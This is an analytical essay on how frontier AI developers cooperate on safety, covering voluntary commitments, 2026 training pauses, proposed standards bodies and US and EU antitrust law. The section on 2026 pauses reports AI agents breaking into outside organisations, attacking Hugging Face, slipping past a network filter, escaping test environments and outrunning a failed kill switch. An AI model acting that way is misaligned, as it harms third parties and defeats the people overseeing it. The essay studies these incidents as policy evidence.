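As firms pull ahead or fall behind, they may see less reason to keep an agreement they made as equals. Equality can both help and hinder cooperation. Bowles and Gintis cite evidence that Americans take part more in community organisations where incomes are more equal. But Askell and colleagues argue that close competitors find it harder to cooperate on safety, because a small advantage from defecting can put either in front. A firm with a comfortable lead can wait for test results without falling behind. The firms might therefore cooperate best if they had similar influence over the rules but were not close in capability, though no study has tested that combination.

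Growing stakes don't necessarily weaken a norm. In the running example of four firms, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values continued testing at 60 and defecting at 12. If all payoffs grow by 5 per cent a round, the value of continued testing rises to 109, so the firm has more to lose by defecting. A single large prize, however, can break the norm. With constant payoffs, the firm will defect if skipping its tests once would also win it a contract worth more than 48, which is eight rounds of ordinary cooperative profit.

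A stock market listing might make such a prize more tempting by bringing in shareholders who want quick growth. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later it announced that it would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company was evidently still willing to wait after listing, but one short delay is a weak test of that willingness.

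A norm that depends on personal promises can weaken when leaders change. Demis Hassabis was head of Google DeepMind when he spoke in favour of a joint pause in January 2026. By December, Ya Libnan was describing him as the company's chair. If someone else now makes the daily decisions, rivals need to know whether that person agrees with him. Written rules, experienced staff and deliberate teaching can help a norm outlast the people who made it. In the Toyama Bay fishing cooperative, for example, older members teach their skills to younger ones.

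All of these arrangements can fail if firms believe the contest will soon be over, because they then have less future cooperation to protect. Even a firm that expects a long contest may defect if it thinks its rivals expect a short one and will defect first. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could lead them to expect a short contest.

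### Why recent history matters

The four firms can illustrate Bowles and Gintis's point about recent history. As before, a firm gains 6 by skipping its tests, and each firm that still tests can take 2.5 from each offender by giving up 1 itself.

| Firms still testing | Loss to each offender | Cost to each firm that punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

If only one firm stops testing, it loses more than it gains, so it has reason to start again. But if two firms stop at the same time, each still comes out 1 ahead, and the other two lose twice as much by punishing them as they would by punishing one. The two careful firms may then stop testing too. So of two industries with identical firms and penalties, one could end up with every firm testing and the other with none, perhaps because two firms in the second faced urgent launches in the same month.

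Once no firm is testing, a firm that resumes alone loses 6 a round, and its penalties are too weak to make the others resume. Three firms would have to resume together to deter the fourth from skipping tests. Keeping the norm going is easier because each firm only has to continue what it is already doing.

Trust is also hard to rebuild after a lapse. In the two-firm example, each firm complies only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. Suppose one firm is 90 per cent sure that its rival is reliable. A reliable firm complies in 95 per cent of rounds and an unreliable one in 20 per cent, so the firm expects its rival to comply with a probability of about 88 per cent. If the rival lapses once, that estimate falls to 47 per cent and the firm stops complying too. One clean round by the rival raises the estimate to just under 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent.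 The rival therefore has to comply alone for two rounds, losing 6 each time, to make up for one lapse. If the rival is unwilling to do this, the firm gets no new evidence that the rival can be trusted.

This kind of trap has less support from field evidence than from theory. Cox and colleagues counted some communities as two cases because they had managed a resource well but later struggled, for example when timber markets arrived. These cases show that cooperation can break down, but conditions had also changed, so they don't show that history alone was responsible.

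A mild response to a first lapse may keep cooperation from collapsing. Ostrom and her colleagues found no commons whose users relied on a grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues also see value in some forgiveness, because it can keep a mistake or misunderstanding from setting off a cycle of distrust. Developers could let a firm make up the tests it missed and pay for a new evaluation. They would still need a heavier penalty for repeated lapses, because a firm could otherwise treat the evaluation as an ordinary cost of being first.

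## What AI developers have agreed and kept since 2023

AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, and some of those promises have become hard to keep. How a firm acted when that happened is better evidence of a working norm than what it signed.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies signed over the following year. Also in July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety and standards.

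At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about those risks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies. Nine include conditions for halting a release. Only eight, covering 40 per cent of the twenty companies that had promised a policy, include conditions for halting development.

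### How well the firms scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

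A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights and had good reason to keep its precautions secret. But its rivals can't tell whether it was being secretive or careless either. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish evidence that others can verify of how they keep each promise.

In summer 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded each area from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The Institute then averaged the results.

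| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

These grades compare companies with the experts' idea of good practice, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise. Some indicators are also open to dispute, such as whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

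The best grade for sharing information was a B+, but the best for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI, was a D+. A firm gives up much less by publishing information than by holding back a model, so this is roughly what one would expect if firms start with the measures that require the least sacrifice.

The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to an agreed danger level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

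### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of the corporate safety policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

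Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that stopped may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the first claim, at least for firms that are level with each other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives another reason for staying near the front, which is that a leading company's safety practices spread to its rivals in a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

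Pressure like this from researchers could sustain a norm without state enforcement, but the only evidence for it here is Amodei's own account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants cite a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that a company that stays ahead to spread good practices spurs its rivals to build dangerous models faster.

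Companies across the industry have weakened their pledges to pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined every company's safety framework. The Institute asked Anthropic to restore its pledge.

Under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause if a rival is close behind. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have to pause unless it counts a few months as a significant lead.

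Anthropic has still sometimes accepted a disadvantage. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, the company was holding back a model in the same months that it had stopped promising to. But rivals can't plan around restraint that Anthropic decides on case by case, and they heard about the lost lead only in October.

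By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of pausing if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms all could verify. Neither offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause or end it. Such a promise is easy to keep because its conditions may never be met.

### What the firms paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026, mostly after their own models caused trouble. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026) dates it to August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began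 releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. It stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's own report, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The September incident was probably the immediate cause, but the earlier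 ones may explain why OpenAI stopped so much at once.

OpenAI said it would end the pause when it was confident in its new safeguards, which left the length up to OpenAI. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns. According to Reuters, that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

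On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. By Anthropic's account, this later delay did not follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

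| What the firm stopped | What came before | How long | What a rival released or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning before release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Also Grok 4.6 |
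| OpenAI: other work with tools on its most capable models | An agent's escape through a network filter | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. None of these releases broke an agreement, because the firms had not agreed to wait for one another. But they also give no sign that one firm's restraint leads another to hold back.

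The pauses are better evidence that firms react to their own accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into another business may face lawsuits, lost customers and a government inquiry, so it has private reasons to stop and fix the problem. Those reasons are useful, but a safety norm also has to restrain firms that have been lucky enough to avoid an accident so far.

### How much the November delay cost

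A six-week delay could be a real sacrifice. If it held up all of Anthropic's progress, it would use up half of a three-month lead. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before, so six weeks of progress would previously have taken about twelve.

But the delay did not stop all progress. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Anthropic did delay the general release of newer frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which may also have cost it some sales.

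Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, though some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

No outsider could see the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin the training. There is one reason to believe that it did delay the training: its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a company that lies to investors in a prospectus can be taken to court. So even this voluntary step is credible partly because the state enforces laws against misleading investors.

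Anthropic has also stopped using each newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors during its first 14 days, except for safety work. This would be even harder to monitor, because the company decides what counts as safety work.

The US government imposed some of the delays in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later faced similar restrictions. Counting the models held back would therefore overstate the firms' voluntary restraint.

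### Three proposals for a common authority

By July 2026, the heads of the three leading developers had each proposed an outside body to oversee frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans:

- Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wanted a standards body like the one that governs American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would submit models for review voluntarily at first, but a review might later become a condition of selling them.
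- Sam Altman of OpenAI took the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model. An international forum led by the United States would certify companies and countries, and those that refused could lose access to advanced models and markets.
- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block a dangerous release from its first day.

Only Hassabis's plan would start as voluntary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body he proposes could also slow the whole industry if necessary. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, a few weeks after publishing it, so he no longer runs one of the firms that would have to follow it.

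### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that industry and democratic governments jointly manage the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction.

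Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity had no scientific basis and were irresponsible. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's sales, but that doesn't make him wrong about the evidence. Still, a firm that sees no danger has no reason to slow its work.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace and don't need to coordinate. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also fit his argument, since no agreement required them. But those incentives had not prevented the break-ins that led to most of the pauses. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments.

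By the end of November, the supporters of a slowdown were asking for laws. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. He also wanted a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a new model to build the next, and government powers to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is close to pacing in the strict sense, though someone would have to set the thresholds.

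Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that only a law could ensure "universal compliance", according to Ya Libnan. His doubt that rivals would follow without compulsion is significant because Anthropic had made more unilateral commitments than most of them. He might also prefer rules that his own company can easily afford, though his argument would still apply to firms that can't.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

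Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had started discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI did not give any rules, members or opening date when it confirmed this.

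Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September the Authority was still a plan, although some headlines implied that it already existed. In November, OpenAI was still calling for common standards, which suggests that the three companies had not yet put any into force.

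The Authority would be weaker than the body Hassabis proposed, because no federal agency would oversee it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both explanations could be true, since Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, says Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

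According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The last task would be especially useful because the sixteen companies that promise to "test" their models may each mean something different by the word.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as possible scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

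Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers at first, although the Authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This resembles the stable coalition of three in the testing example, with Meta as the firm outside it. But Meta may stay out because it disagrees with the plan, and its models may not yet be dangerous enough to matter much. If they become that dangerous, the three members will be protected against only part of the risk.

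The companies also had not said what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Unlike an expelled stockbroker, a developer expelled from the Authority could stay in business. The Authority could publicise a lapse, or large customers could require its certificate, but the reports don't mention any plan for either.

### Three joint statements

On 29 September that year, the heads of five developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) gives the accord's subtitle as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes the accord under that name as a step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open.

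The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed in November, and King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace in December.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Hassabis, most prominently. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch |
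| Duties | Monitor models in training and use, meet regularly and set safety standards | Disclose risks, warn others early, follow common standards and shut down failing systems | Share responsibility for foreseeable harms |
| Checks | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Some independent testing | None reported |
| Penalties | None from outside, though the board committee should enforce repairs | Not yet clear | None reported |

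The last column is weak evidence of any company's support, because a company can attend a reception without signing a document. The National also reports that the organisers did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

The White House accord has the widest support among the leading American developers, including Meta, which had opposed the standards body. It may have been easy to sign. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord is only 308 words long and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that every frontier developer already had the controls it requires. That argument may be too harsh, because a few months earlier the Future of Life Institute had found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked truly independent audits. An outside auditor could be a real change for some of them. But each company chooses its own auditor,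 and the accord doesn't require it to show rivals the result.

The regular meetings promised in the accord could help firms settle misunderstandings before cooperation breaks down, though Barrett's work suggests that firms that meet often may also forgive one another too readily.

The Paris Call has more specific duties but less support among the most important companies and governments. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it. Its promise to shut down failing systems would also be hard to keep, even for a signatory that fully intended to. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

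Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission was at the time investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The agency might treat a false claim to follow the accord as deceptive, but it would be punishing the claim rather than the missing safeguard, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would avoid the penalty.

The signatories acknowledged that their measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. AI Central suspects they want to write the rules for their smaller competitors. The accord could also delay a law. In experiments, voluntary programmes reduced people's support for strict regulation most when every company in the industry had joined, and six large signatories standing beside the president may look like the whole industry to voters who haven't heard of the other firms.

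## Antitrust law and the cost to outsiders

The companies that signed the White House accord are competitors, and antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce or when to sell. Customers benefit from that rule, because companies can gain from a joint slowdown even when it makes nobody safer.

Suppose four developers each train two new models a year, and each model costs 1 billion dollars to train. A developer that trained only one would lose customers to the others. If all four agree to train only one, each keeps its customers and saves 1 billion dollars a year, while customers wait longer for better models. The developers would like this deal even if their models were perfectly safe. They might also believe that it reduces risk, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether profit or safety mattered more to them.

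The conditions that sustain a safety norm, such as having a few patient firms that can detect and punish cheating, also sustain price fixing. An evaluator's report that reassures rivals about a firm's testing might also reveal when the firm plans its next release, which is information a cartel could use.

### A safety defence that failed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law on agreements between firms, bans those "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually apply it in one of two ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking what harm they did or why the firms made them. Price fixing, dividing up customers and joint limits on output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether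 the benefits to competition outweigh the harm to it. They sometimes also apply the rule of reason to limits on output if the product could not exist without an agreement, as with the rules of a sports league.

Safety does not clearly count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court could not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself was harmful.

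Developers who want a joint slowdown make a very similar argument, that competition leads them to release models too early. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor says the 1978 case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

Developers can still argue that a safety norm helps competition. If customers can't judge a model's safety themselves, a shared test lets them compare models, so a careful firm may win sales it would otherwise have lost. This argument is much stronger for a shared test than for a pause, which gives customers nothing new to compare.

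### From test methods to a joint slowdown

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats, which officials have long accepted, from discussing release dates and the pace of development. The table's rough ranking is based on that distinction and on Felstead's analysis.

| What the firms agree to do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though each chooses to test or pause | Very low | Section 1 applies only to agreements |
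| Share reports of attacks, weaknesses and defences | Low | They need not reveal prices or plans |
| Develop test methods together | Low | Each still decides what to release |
| Release only models that pass a common test | Uncertain | The test may improve products but also delay them |
| Stop work when a rival's model fails a test | High | One firm's result limits another's output |
| Slow the pace of development together | Highest | A court may call it a limit on output, illegal per se |

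The details of an agreement can change its antitrust risk. Felstead discusses four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on similar models when one model shows dangerous abilities. If each firm decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause together could be illegal per se. In the third version, each firm signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one firm's model fails. The firms would then have a better case for the rule of reason, because the auditor is independent and uses objective tests. In the last version, a law requires the pause, and firms that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

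Courts also don't treat firms as conspirators merely because each watches the others and responds. Four developers could therefore lawfully keep testing because each expects the others to stop testing if it stops. But the meetings, pledges and joint penalties that would help them reach this outcome could become evidence of an illegal agreement.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of paying customers across the country (Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They say the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other executives' public replies that day. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially as Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting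 evaluators, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

### Standards bodies and European law

American law treats standards bodies more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards organisations. The Act can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. But its protection for a standards organisation doesn't extend to the companies that take part. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act also excludes agreements that restrict output. The standards authority that three developers are planning could probably rely on the Act when writing common tests, but not when setting a common pace of development.

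In the European Union, firms can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They have to show that the agreement:

1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. contains no restriction that it doesn't need;
4. does not let them eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

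In 1999 the European Commission used the equivalent provision of an earlier treaty to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient machines. The Commission counted both the environmental benefit and customers' lower electricity bills. A common minimum standard for AI models might qualify similarly. A slowdown by all the leading developers would be less likely to meet the last two conditions, and it is unclear how far lower risk for people who never use the models would count as a benefit to consumers.

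### How much the law deters

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more. A researcher who finds a weakness that may affect a rival's model has to ask her company's lawyers before calling the rival, and they can't quickly tell her whether the call is legal. The article cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. He said the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

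The people who wrote the article helped shape a bill that would change the law, so they are not neutral. Meserole's account also seems to conflict with an April Bloomberg report, mentioned in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. Both could be true if the companies were sharing only very limited information.

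Other experts think antitrust law already allows much cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told an interviewer that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more scope for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only released models because they feared regulators, but reluctance to show a competitor an unfinished product would explain it just as well.

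A small legal risk can deter a firm from doing something that is probably lawful. If sharing test findings is worth 5 million dollars to a firm but carries a 2 per cent chance of a lawsuit that costs 300 million, the expected cost is 6 million, so the firm won't share. Its lawyers could agree with Kanter about the law and still advise against sharing. The public would have gained from safer models but has no say in the decision.

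The two sides also tend to have different agreements in mind. Kanter was defending ordinary safety work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal, so the companies' fear of the law seems justified in that case.

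### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would protect some joint slowdowns as well as information sharing. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Firms could exchange information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit training, testing or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for its approval.

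A firm facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no substantial purpose besides reducing the risk. The four developers that each saved a billion dollars would therefore need to persuade a court that the saving was incidental. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it would probably increase the covered risks overall.

The bill would do less to help firms enforce a norm. Its protection for sharing information and assistance does not allow boycotts, and its provision on joint delays does not mention punishing a firm that breaks an agreement. The Justice Department would also have to keep the notices secret from the public, so a small developer or a customer might not learn of a slowdown in time to object.

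Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a similar text from June, which would have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But the Senate had still not begun debating its defence bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed an exemption for AI developers. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, a model for the Banks and Schiff bill, was due to expire on 11 December.

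Schiff doesn't think legal permission to cooperate is enough. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he says competition makes voluntary self-regulation hard to sustain.

### What the agencies have offered

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July.

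On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on cyber threats to AI. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked.

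The Justice Department published a memo about AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as guidance on how companies should use AI and comply with existing law, which is a separate question from what rivals may agree to do. Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on joint safety work by then, though many of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts had asked for it in November. Most of them opposed a formal antitrust exemption.

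Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, but it would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Another existing law, the Defense Production Act, offers firmer protection. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the Act lets the president initiate voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. The Attorney General must find that no less restrictive approach would work, and the government must normally publish the agreement. President Trump has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. If he used it for AI safety, outsiders would probably learn more than under the Banks and Schiff bill.

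### Whether a safety club protects its members

Even a lawful safety standard could keep competitors out. The argument has three premises:

1. Much of the cost of meeting a standard is the same for large and small firms.
2. The leading firms write the standard.
3. Customers avoid firms that don't meet it.

If all three are true, a standard can drive out small firms and let the leaders charge more, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

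The claim about costs is the easiest to accept, since a test that costs a large developer a negligible share of its revenue may cost a small one a tenth. Open-weight developers may be unable to comply however much they spend. If a standard requires a firm to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, a firm whose customers run copies on their own computers will fail to meet it. That inability may be a real safety problem, but the standard would also benefit firms that sell closed models.

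Leading firms do have an incentive to write rules that suit them. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires in buildings, did something similar in 1980. They faced competition from plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard, and recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting. The association rejected plastic conduit by four votes. A plastic-conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to grant the steel companies antitrust immunity.

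It is less certain how far customers would avoid firms outside an AI standard. Many might ignore the standard, as they ignore safety tests now. If large customers required a certificate, firms would have a stronger reason to test, but an unfair standard would also do more harm.

Keeping a firm out can benefit the public. Suppose a newcomer's model would be worth 30 million dollars to the firm and its customers together, but the required tests cost 40 million, so the firm gives up. If the untested model had a one in a thousand chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage, the expected harm would be 100 million, and the public would be better off without it. If the possible damage were only 1 billion, the expected harm would be 1 million, and the standard would cause a net loss of 29 million dollars.

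### Keeping the standard open

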